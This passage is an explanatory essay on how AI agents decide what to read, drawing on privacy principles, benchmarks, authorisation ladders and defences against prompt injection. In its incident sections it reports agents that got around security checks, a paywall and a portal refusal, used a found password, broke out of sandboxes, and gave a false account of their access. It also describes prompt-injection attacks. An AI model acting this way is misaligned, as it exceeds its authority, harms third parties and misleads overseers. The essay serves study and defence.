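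An inbox also contains other people's information. A friend who emails the user about a divorce is writing to the user, not to an agent or the company that runs it. The user can let the agent read their own diary but can't consent on the friend's behalf.

### Two ways to judge a search

In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed that privacy depends on "contextual integrity", meaning that a flow of information is acceptable if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. A patient who tells a doctor about a pregnancy expects the doctor to tell the nurse, but not the patient's employer. The norms cover who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared, such as in confidence. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) points out that dividing information into secret and public can't capture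 these norms, because the same item may be fine to share with family but wrong to share with a colleague.

The data minimisation rule in Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) turn this rule into a test that a developer can apply to each piece of data. If the agent could complete the task correctly without it, the agent shouldn't read it, even if it would provide useful confirmation.

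An agent can break one of the two rules without breaking the other. If it reads 20 of the user's work emails to find a phone number that appears in the first one, it has read more than it needed but probably hasn't broken any norm. If it opens a colleague's personnel file to get a birth date for a surprise party, it may read only the field it needs, but the colleague didn't give the employer that date for that purpose.

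Whether an agent needs to read something also depends on whether it can ask the user instead. If the user could answer in a few seconds, it's hard to argue that the agent needed to read a year of messages.

### An example: a colleague's address

Suppose a user writes, "Send Priya her replacement laptop. She's working from home this month." The agent needs an address and could look in three places.

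| Source | Why the address is there | What else the agent might read |
|---|---|---|
| Staff directory | Employees list their details so that colleagues can reach them | Little, if it looks up one entry |
| User's mailbox | Priya once invited the user to dinner | Other messages from Priya, and colleagues' remarks about her |
| HR file | The employer needs it for pay and emergencies | Her salary, bank details and sick notes |

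The directory satisfies both rules, so the agent can check it without asking. If it lists only Priya's office, the agent has to decide whether to look further.

It is less clear whether the agent may search the mailbox. Priya gave the user her address for a purpose fairly similar to delivering a laptop she is expecting, though she may not want a courier firm to have it. Searching for "address" in messages from Priya would expose much less than searching for "Priya" in the whole mailbox. But the address may be out of date, so the agent might intrude on her messages and still send the laptop to the wrong place.

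Looking up Priya's address in the HR file fails the test of contextual integrity, even if the agent opens only the address field, because she gave her employer the address for other purposes. The test doesn't depend on whether the user's login gives access to the file. But the same look-up may be proper if the user works in HR and sends equipment to staff as part of the job.

If the directory doesn't help, Priya may be the best person to ask, because she knows where she is staying and can decide who gets her address. The agent could say to the user, "The directory has only Priya's office address. Do you know where she wants the laptop, or shall I ask her?"

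### How much agents read

In PrivacyPeek, Zhang, Han and colleagues gave ten agents 1,182 tasks with invented records, in areas such as healthcare and finance. Nobody tried to trick the agents, and they could complete every task using only data the researchers had specified in advance. In one task, the agent needs two laboratory results and can request either those two fields or the whole patient record, which also contains the patient's national identity number and home address.

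In 7% to 52% of tasks, the agents read personal data they didn't need. The researchers gave five of the models a privacy instruction and repeated the test.

| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks with unnecessary reading | The same, with a privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 48% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 29% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 21% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 16% | 10% |
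| Qwen3 4B | 71% | 11% | 7% |

The instruction helped every model, but more than half of the problem remained. Models that completed more tasks also tended to read more than they needed. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest completion rate (86%) and the highest rate of unnecessary reading (52%). But GPT-5.1 completed nearly as many tasks with less than half as much unnecessary reading, so an agent doesn't have to read widely to be useful. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better or worse.

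Vague requests lead agents to read more. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 requests in precise, moderately specific and vague versions, all of which required the same tools. Seven models called almost exactly the necessary tools when the wording was precise, but 2.7 times as many when it was vague. An agent that only has to check a bank balance might also fetch the user's transactions and card details. People reviewed 340 of the extra calls and judged 71% unwanted, 17% neutral and 12% wanted.

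Zhang, Wan and colleagues suggest that agents behave as if missing something were worse than reading too much. Let *m* be the cost of leaving out a tool that the task needs and *u* the cost of calling one that it doesn't. An agent that minimises the expected cost calls a tool if the chance that the task needs it is greater than:

u ÷ (m + u)

If leaving out a needed tool is four times as bad as calling an unneeded one, the threshold is 20%, and the agent will make calls that are probably unnecessary. Many more tools pass the threshold when the request is vague. The researchers offer this as an interpretation and haven't shown that models work this way. If it is right, training that never penalises reading, like PPP's, would bring *u* close to zero and make almost any look-up seem worthwhile.

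*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what web agents do when a form requires information that is missing from the user's material for the task. The agents could also reach more sensitive sources, such as medical documents or account pages, and the forms encouraged them to give extra detail. On a medical form, GPT-5.4 opened 17% of the sensitive sources when the user's material was complete and 58% when one item was missing. On a job application, three models made up an email address in every run instead of looking for the real one. But on a travel booking, several models opened more of the sensitive sources when nothing was missing. Each result comes from only ten runs. The simulated user never stepped in, so the test doesn't show how the agents would have behaved with someone available to answer.

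### What agents disclose

Most earlier tests measured only what agents disclose. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) covers data minimisation by web agents, but according to Zhang, Han and colleagues it checks what the agent sends out, not what it reads. *PrivacyLens* (2024) had another agent do the preliminary work and judged each model only on the final action, using norms from the United States.

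CIMemories (2025) tests assistants with saved memories. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), the test gives a model a detailed profile of an invented person and a task, such as writing to a landlord, and labels the facts that would be inappropriate to share. However, *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that many of these labels are missing from the published data, which makes the test's results hard to reproduce.

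Goel and Gurevych tested 15 newer agents on 117 everyday requests, such as sending a colleague the office supplies from a shopping list that also contains personal items. On average, the agents disclosed something inappropriate in 68% of cases. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98%. The researchers kept scenarios in which other models had disclosed too much, so these figures are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary use. But Claude still included everything it was supposed to share in 81% of cases, so an agent can evidently see private information and leave it out while sharing what the task requires.

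One run without a leak is weak evidence that an agent will keep private information safe. *AgentCIScope* (2026), which tested 12 agents on 936 tasks, found that leaks increased when agents repeated the tasks.

Ngong and colleagues tested seven models on 62 scenarios. The models revealed inappropriate information in their final output in 24% to 40% of scenarios, but private information went somewhere it shouldn't have at some stage of the task in 82% to 94%. The second range also counts cases in which the user put too much in her own request, so it doesn't measure how often agents read too much. It also relies on a language model's judgement, which gave 82% for GPT-5 where simple keyword matching gave 53%. Many of the problems arose because a calendar or email tool returned more than the task required, which an agent can't avoid by searching carefully if the tool has no narrower option.

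Preventing an agent from reading private information it doesn't need is a stronger safeguard than relying on it not to disclose what it has read. After each task, PrivacyPeek asked the agent a question designed to draw out private information. When GPT-5.1 had read something it didn't need, it kept that information out of both its original answer and its reply to this question in only 18.5% of cases.

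### What regulators have published

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on AI agents in January 2026. According to its announcement on Wired-Gov, *New ICO ‘Tech Futures’ report on agentic AI*, agents might process more personal information than a task needs, and organisations are tempted to define their purposes too broadly because agents' work is open-ended. This matters for data minimisation because a purpose such as "helping staff with their work" could justify reading almost anything, while "finding a delivery address for this laptop" justifies reading only one field. The report gives the ICO's early views and, as Inside Privacy notes, isn't formal guidance.

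Spain's data protection authority issued guidance on agentic AI on 18 February 2026. According to Iglesias's summary, *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, the organisation responsible for the data must design and document how data flows through an agent. An organisation that followed this would have to decide in advance whether its agents search mailboxes for addresses, rather than leave the choice to the model.

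### How to limit what the agent reads

The most dependable way to limit what an agent reads is to limit what its tools can return. A directory tool that accepts a name and returns one address can't expose anyone's salary. If a tool has to offer more, the agent should make a narrow request first and widen it only if that fails. Warnings inside the data are a poor substitute. In PrivacyPeek, five of the ten agents were more likely to reveal private information that carried a confidentiality marker than information that didn't, and only three were clearly less likely. The two groups contained different tasks, so the markers may not have caused the difference, but they clearly didn't reliably prevent agents from revealing private information.

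The agent should also try the least sensitive source first, even if a more sensitive one is likelier to have the answer. The comparison of searching and asking can include this by adding a privacy cost, *v*, for everything the agent reads along the way:

q(a − eL) > s + v

In the earlier example, where a wrong answer took 30 minutes to fix, the expected saving was 2.1 minutes and the search took half a minute. The agent should therefore ask the user instead of searching if the intrusion is worse than losing 1.6 minutes of the user's time. A search intrudes on privacy even if it finds nothing, so searching a sensitive place is a particularly bad choice when the agent is unlikely to find the answer there. The formula is less convincing when the intrusion affects someone else, such as Priya, because saving the user two minutes doesn't compensate her.

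Developers can also have the agent review its planned look-ups. Zhang, Wan and colleagues had agents explain why the user's request required each planned tool call, then delete the calls they couldn't justify. This reduced unnecessary access to personal data by 43%, although the agents also called slightly fewer of the tools they needed (89%, down from 94%). When agents wrote justifications but didn't delete any calls, they accessed 9% more unnecessary data than before, perhaps because it is easy to find a reason for reading something.

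A check just before the agent sends anything can catch disclosures that the other limits miss. Cheong and colleagues removed more than 96% of unauthorised disclosures this way. When they instead told agents which sources and fields they could use, the agents still disclosed too much in 77% of completed tasks. The final check, however, comes too late to stop the agent from reading private information.

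Finally, the agent should tell the user where it looked, as in "I got this from the staff directory." This information should come from the tool logs, because the agent's own account may be wrong. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a columnist's claim that Muse, Meta's AI agent, had read his private messages without permission (*Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*). Muse told him it had seen only notifications, but he found signs that it was copying his message database. Meta denies that Muse read the messages without his consent. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) tried to read the same kind of database with his own program, but macOS blocked it. He thinks Meta is probably right about the access, but that Muse made up its explanation. A reliable log would have helped settle whether Muse read the messages.

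### Does asking protect privacy?

Asking can expose private information too. The user may answer with more than the agent needs, as Emma did in some of her requests. If the agent asks in a team channel whether Priya is still staying with her sister, the whole team learns about her living arrangements. If the parcel is a gift, asking Priya for her address could spoil the surprise. Agents can reduce these risks by asking privately and only for the missing detail.

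Searching may be no more discreet than asking the user, because a query gives information to whoever runs the tool. *ToolMinimize* (2026) examined the calls that three models made in 20 realistic tasks and found unnecessary personal data in 81% to 88% of them. Even when models were given a privacy instruction, the lowest rate was over a third. An agent that puts Priya's name and her reason for working from home into a web search tells an outside company more than it would have by asking the user.

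A more practical objection is that users will tire of privacy prompts, as they do of other needless questions, and prompts that users approve without reading protect nobody. Some people also welcome extra reading by the agent. In OverAct, when requests were vague, reviewers wanted 16% of the extra calls and were neutral about another 20%.

One default for what private information an agent may read won't suit everyone. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study in which 203 people in the United States decided what a future assistant could share with various apps. Their choices differed widely, and the same person might let an app use their location for one purpose but not for another.

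An agent could instead check ordinary sources such as the directory without asking, and ask before it searches private messages or anything about someone's health. It could offer to remember the answer, provided the permission specifies a purpose as well as a source. "You can search my mailbox for delivery addresses" would let the agent look for Priya's address the next time she needs a parcel, but not read her messages to find out why she is working from home.

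## When does looking exceed what the agent was authorised to do?

A user can tell an agent that it may search a mailbox for delivery addresses, but most of what an agent can reach comes with no such permission. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident during replays of earlier internal work, in which an agent noticed that a computing resource it relied on had disappeared. While looking for it, the agent entered other machines belonging to the same employee, then tried and failed to enter colleagues' machines. OpenAI rates the incident as low in severity and says the agent had no good reason to try the colleagues' machines.

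### Access and authority

An agent has technical access to whatever its tools can open, but it has authority to use only what the user or the system's owner has permitted. Finding an unlocked folder, a working link or a password in a file doesn't show that the agent may use what it has found.

Users seldom list what an agent may read, so the agent has to infer much of its authority from the purpose of the request. "Check this invoice against my bank statement" gives permission to open the statement, but not the tax returns in the same folder. If the purpose doesn't make clear whether the agent may open something, the permission is itself missing information. The agent might find a written policy that settles the question, but it can't settle it by testing whether the folder opens.

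### Least privilege and read-only rules

Least privilege, a long-standing principle of computer security, means giving a program only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task lasts. To send a client the price the user agreed, an agent needs the project folder, the messages exchanged with that client and the ability to send one message. Many people would probably connect their whole mailbox and leave it connected. Narrower access limits what a careless search can find, and what an attacker can find by misleading the agent.

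In Plan mode, Codex allows exploration that doesn't change tracked files. This rule protects the project's integrity but not its confidentiality, because an agent that opens a salary list learns the salaries even if it leaves the list unchanged. The rule does little harm in a repository that the user has opened for the agent, but in a company's shared drive it would allow the agent to read everything.

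Reading can also have effects of its own. Opening a one-time link uses it up, and some databases charge for each query.

### A ladder of inspection

One way to apply these ideas is to sort the places an agent might look for an answer into five levels, each requiring more permission than the last.

| Where the answer might be | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Material supplied with the task | An attached contract | Look freely |
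| The project workspace | Other files in the repository | Look freely, but don't use any passwords it comes across |
| The user's wider accounts | Calendar, mailbox, personal folders | Ask permission to look, unless the user has already given it for this purpose |
| Other people's systems | A colleague's mailbox, a government website | Read what the owner offers to the public, and otherwise ask the owner or stop |
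| Anything that needs a credential not given for the task | An administrator's account | Stop, and tell the user what it can't reach |

The user can authorise the agent to read their own calendar but not a colleague's mailbox, even if the user's login works there. Permission for the fourth step therefore has to come from someone other than the user.

An agent may come across a password while reading at the second step, where it was free to look. It exceeds its authorisation only if it uses the password to log in. It should probably mention the password to the user, who may not know that it is in a project file.

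Being refused is different from finding nothing. An agent that finds nothing in the configuration files has good reason to try the issue tracker. But if a website blocks a request, or requires a login or a fee, its owner has restricted who is authorised to use it. The agent may look for the same fact in another source it is allowed to use, but it shouldn't try to get around the restriction.

### "May I check your calendar?"

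Suppose a user writes, "Find two hours next week for me to go over the budget with Tom." If the agent asks, "When are you free next week?", the user might spend three minutes checking five days of their calendar for gaps and typing them out. If the agent instead asks, "May I check your calendar?", the user can answer in about 15 seconds.

Let *a* be the time the user needs to answer the original question and *c* the time needed to answer the request for permission. The user agrees with probability *g*, the search takes *s*, and it finds the answer with probability *q*. If the user refuses or the calendar doesn't help, the agent asks the original question after all. Requesting permission is cheaper when:

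c + gs < gqa

If the search also takes 15 seconds, and *g* and *q* are both 90%, the left side is about 0.5 minutes and the right side about 2.4, so asking permission to look saves nearly two minutes. The two routes take the same time when the original question takes about 35 seconds to answer. If the agent only needs to know whether Thursday afternoon is all right, it should ask that question directly.

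If the user refuses permission to look, the agent has to interrupt again to ask for the information. It can avoid this by offering both options at once: "May I check your calendar for gaps, or would you rather give me a time?" If the user lets the permission stand for future meetings, *c* falls to zero. Asking for permission doesn't help much when the user is away, because the agent has to wait for that reply too.

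### Documented cases

OpenAI tested the agent that went looking for the missing resource because an earlier version of its safeguards had failed to prevent more serious behaviour. In one case, while working on a problem, the agent noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private. Nobody had given it permission to see them, but it tried to recover them, and when a security check stopped it, it found a way around the check. OpenAI says that earlier models would stop at such a barrier and return to the user, whereas this one often kept trying. The company paused internal use of the model until it had built new safeguards.

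On 18 June 2026, another OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in Australia and began with routine use of a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance programme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that when the portal refused it some information, the agent got around the refusal and reached files that weren't public. OpenAI says that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. The agent was authorised to use the public part of the portal, but that authorisation ended where the portal refused it access. The government's own systems missed the breach, and OpenAI didn't notify the government until 10 September, 12 weeks later, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian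 government health portal* (2026) reports.

Anthropic's models have done similar things. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended action, including working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access control. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* counts two cases in which Claude reached paid public data this way. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026), Anthropic confirmed on 25 October that Claude had obtained the state of Georgia's aggregate voter counts without human authorisation, which seems to be one of those two cases. Claude was working on a statistics project, and a spokesperson quoted in IBTimes UK's *Claude Bypassed a Paywall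 to Access US Election Data* said it had acted "without being asked to".

Claude lacked authority to take the Georgia figures without paying, even though they were not secret and it did not touch the voter registration system. Only the user could decide whether the figures were worth the price, so Claude should have stopped and asked, "The state charges for this data. Do you want to buy it, or should I look for a free source?"

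In another case, Claude had been instructed to tell the user if it couldn't open a web page by the approved means, and to suggest alternatives, such as having the user open the page. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes how a near-final version of the model opened a page by a forbidden route instead. In its reasoning, it acknowledged the rule but argued that a literal reading would put too many pages out of reach. It didn't tell the user what it had done. An earlier version, accidentally logged out of a service during a test, tried to get back in although it hadn't been given the password.

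The case closest to the password in a file happened during a hacking exercise in January 2026. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 reached an unrelated organisation's machine, found a password in a file there and used it. It then saw one person's personal information. Claude had permission to break into a practice target and believed that this machine was part of the exercise. It had also tried eight times to abandon the task, which had become impossible. The other three cases, disclosed in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, also arose in hacking tests. Agents in such tests are told to seek access, so these cases are weak evidence about agents doing office work, though those agents could also be wrong about who owns a system.

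### How often it happens

In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model responses it monitored internally. That could still be nearly 100 attempts per million responses, and the figure excludes any attempts the monitoring missed.

Agents exceed their authorisation much more often when developers set out to tempt them. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to limit which files and network connections a program can reach. Most of the tasks could only be solved by leaving the sandbox, so an obedient agent would have had to report that it couldn't finish. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug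 hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports lower figures from Siren, an Anthropic evaluation that also used weakened sandboxes. Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, while the newest models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. The rate evidently depends on the scenarios and the definition of misuse, but newer models did far better in both sets of results. Some of the improvement may not carry over to real work. Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

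### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Looking also exposes the agent to prompt injection, a risk that asking mostly avoids. In prompt injection, a file, email or web page contains instructions written for the agent. Suppose an agent searches a shared folder for a client's price, and one document contains an instruction for AI assistants to forward the folder's contents to an outside address. If the agent obeys, it treats the document's author as if they had the user's authority.

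The ladder of inspection doesn't protect an agent from instructions planted in the text it reads. Anyone may read a public web page, but it is also an easy place for a stranger to leave instructions. An agent that checks 30 pages before asking its user a question reads text from up to 30 strangers, when it could have asked at once and read only the user's reply.

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 includes results from a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with government institutes and model developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they tended to work against several models. In these attacks, an attacker tries to make an agent leak private data, destroy data or spend money, among other things. The table shows how likely an attacker was to succeed within 15 attempts.

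| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The attacker succeeded on a single attempt 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published the comparison itself, so an independent repeat would be useful. The Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the others may have had some.

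Anthropic warns that testing a model against a fixed set of attacks can make it look safer than it is, because real attackers adapt. In a test on coding tasks, an adaptive attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. When Opus 5 could reason first, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. That number fell to four when Anthropic added a check that scans what tools return before the model acts on it.

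Prompt injection attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of 129 browser test scenarios without safeguards, and in none with Anthropic's strongest protection, which also blocks dangerous actions. The true success rate with that protection could still be about 2%, given the number of scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI had conceded in December that the problem may never be fully solved.

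Newer results are mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

The Gray Swan scenarios concern harmful actions, so they don't show how an agent would respond to a planted falsehood. A document with the wrong price can do damage without containing a hidden instruction. The agent should treat what it reads as evidence about the facts and never as a source of permission. An instruction in a project file to "use the administrator account for this" gives the agent no additional authority.

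### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it limits | What it fails to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Files and connections outside a boundary | Misuse of what lies inside, and leaks through permitted connections |
| Folder and account limits | Which sources the agent can read | Reading sensitive material in a permitted folder |
| Permission prompts | Looking that the user would refuse | Looking that the user approves without thinking |
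| Logs and monitoring | Overreach that continues or recurs | A first intrusion that nobody notices in time |
| Training | How often the agent tries | Rare attempts and unfamiliar situations |

A correctly configured sandbox works even if the agent ignores its instructions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found various misconfigured sandboxes that its models had made use of, though none of these led to a breach of outside systems. Even a sound sandbox usually has to allow some connections, and permission to contact a site covers everything the agent can do there. VentureBeat describes a test of Cowork, an Anthropic agent that a user had connected to a folder of confidential files. An attacker's document in the same folder led the agent to send private data through a connection that the sandbox allowed.

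A folder limit wouldn't have stopped that attack either, because the user had chosen the folder. It's safer if an agent that reads unfamiliar documents can't also reach private files and send messages.

Besides tiring users, permission prompts require them to judge risks they may not understand. After looking at Cowork, the programmer Simon Willison objected that it was unfair to expect non-programmers to watch for suspicious actions. Users can judge a prompt such as "May I check your calendar for gaps next week?" more easily than a list of commands.

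Logs are useful only if they record what the agent read as well as what it changed, because an agent can breach confidentiality without changing anything. Someone also has to check them. OpenAI now has a monitor that reviews the whole session, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence doesn't. The monitor can pause the agent and alert the user. In replays of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, but they missed the agent that tried to get into colleagues' machines.

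OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept them behaving as intended for longer. This matters for permissions because an agent may need to follow a limit in the sixth hour that the user set in the first minute. Telling agents the rules also reduced their attempts to cross the boundary in Siren. But according to Exame, Anthropic warns developers in its documentation that a model's behaviour is not a security control.

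### Do tight limits bring back needless questions?

One objection to tight limits is that the agent will go back to asking about things it could have looked up. OpenAI acknowledges that the first version of its new safeguards was deliberately conservative, and it has since been adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

The number of questions an agent has to ask the user depends on what it is allowed to read. Suppose a task takes 20 look-ups, 18 in the project folder and two in the user's mailbox. If the agent needs approval for each one, at 15 seconds each, the user spends five minutes approving. If the mailbox is off-limits, the user has to find two facts in it, which might take six minutes. If the agent can read the project folder freely and needs one approval for the mailbox, the user spends 15 seconds. Anthropic makes a similar argument for sandboxes, which let an agent work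 without repeated approvals inside a boundary the user has already set.

A limit's burden can still outweigh its benefit. If it adds two minutes to every task and prevents one overreach in 10,000 tasks, users spend about 333 hours for each overreach prevented. That is a lot of time to spend keeping an agent away from a state's published vote counts, but little if the limit protects a hospital's patient records.

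An agent that asks for missing credentials or access less often may be exceeding its authorisation. Such requests made up 12% of the stops that Anthropic sampled in Claude Code. An agent could have avoided some of those stops by using any password it found, and it would have looked more independent as a result.
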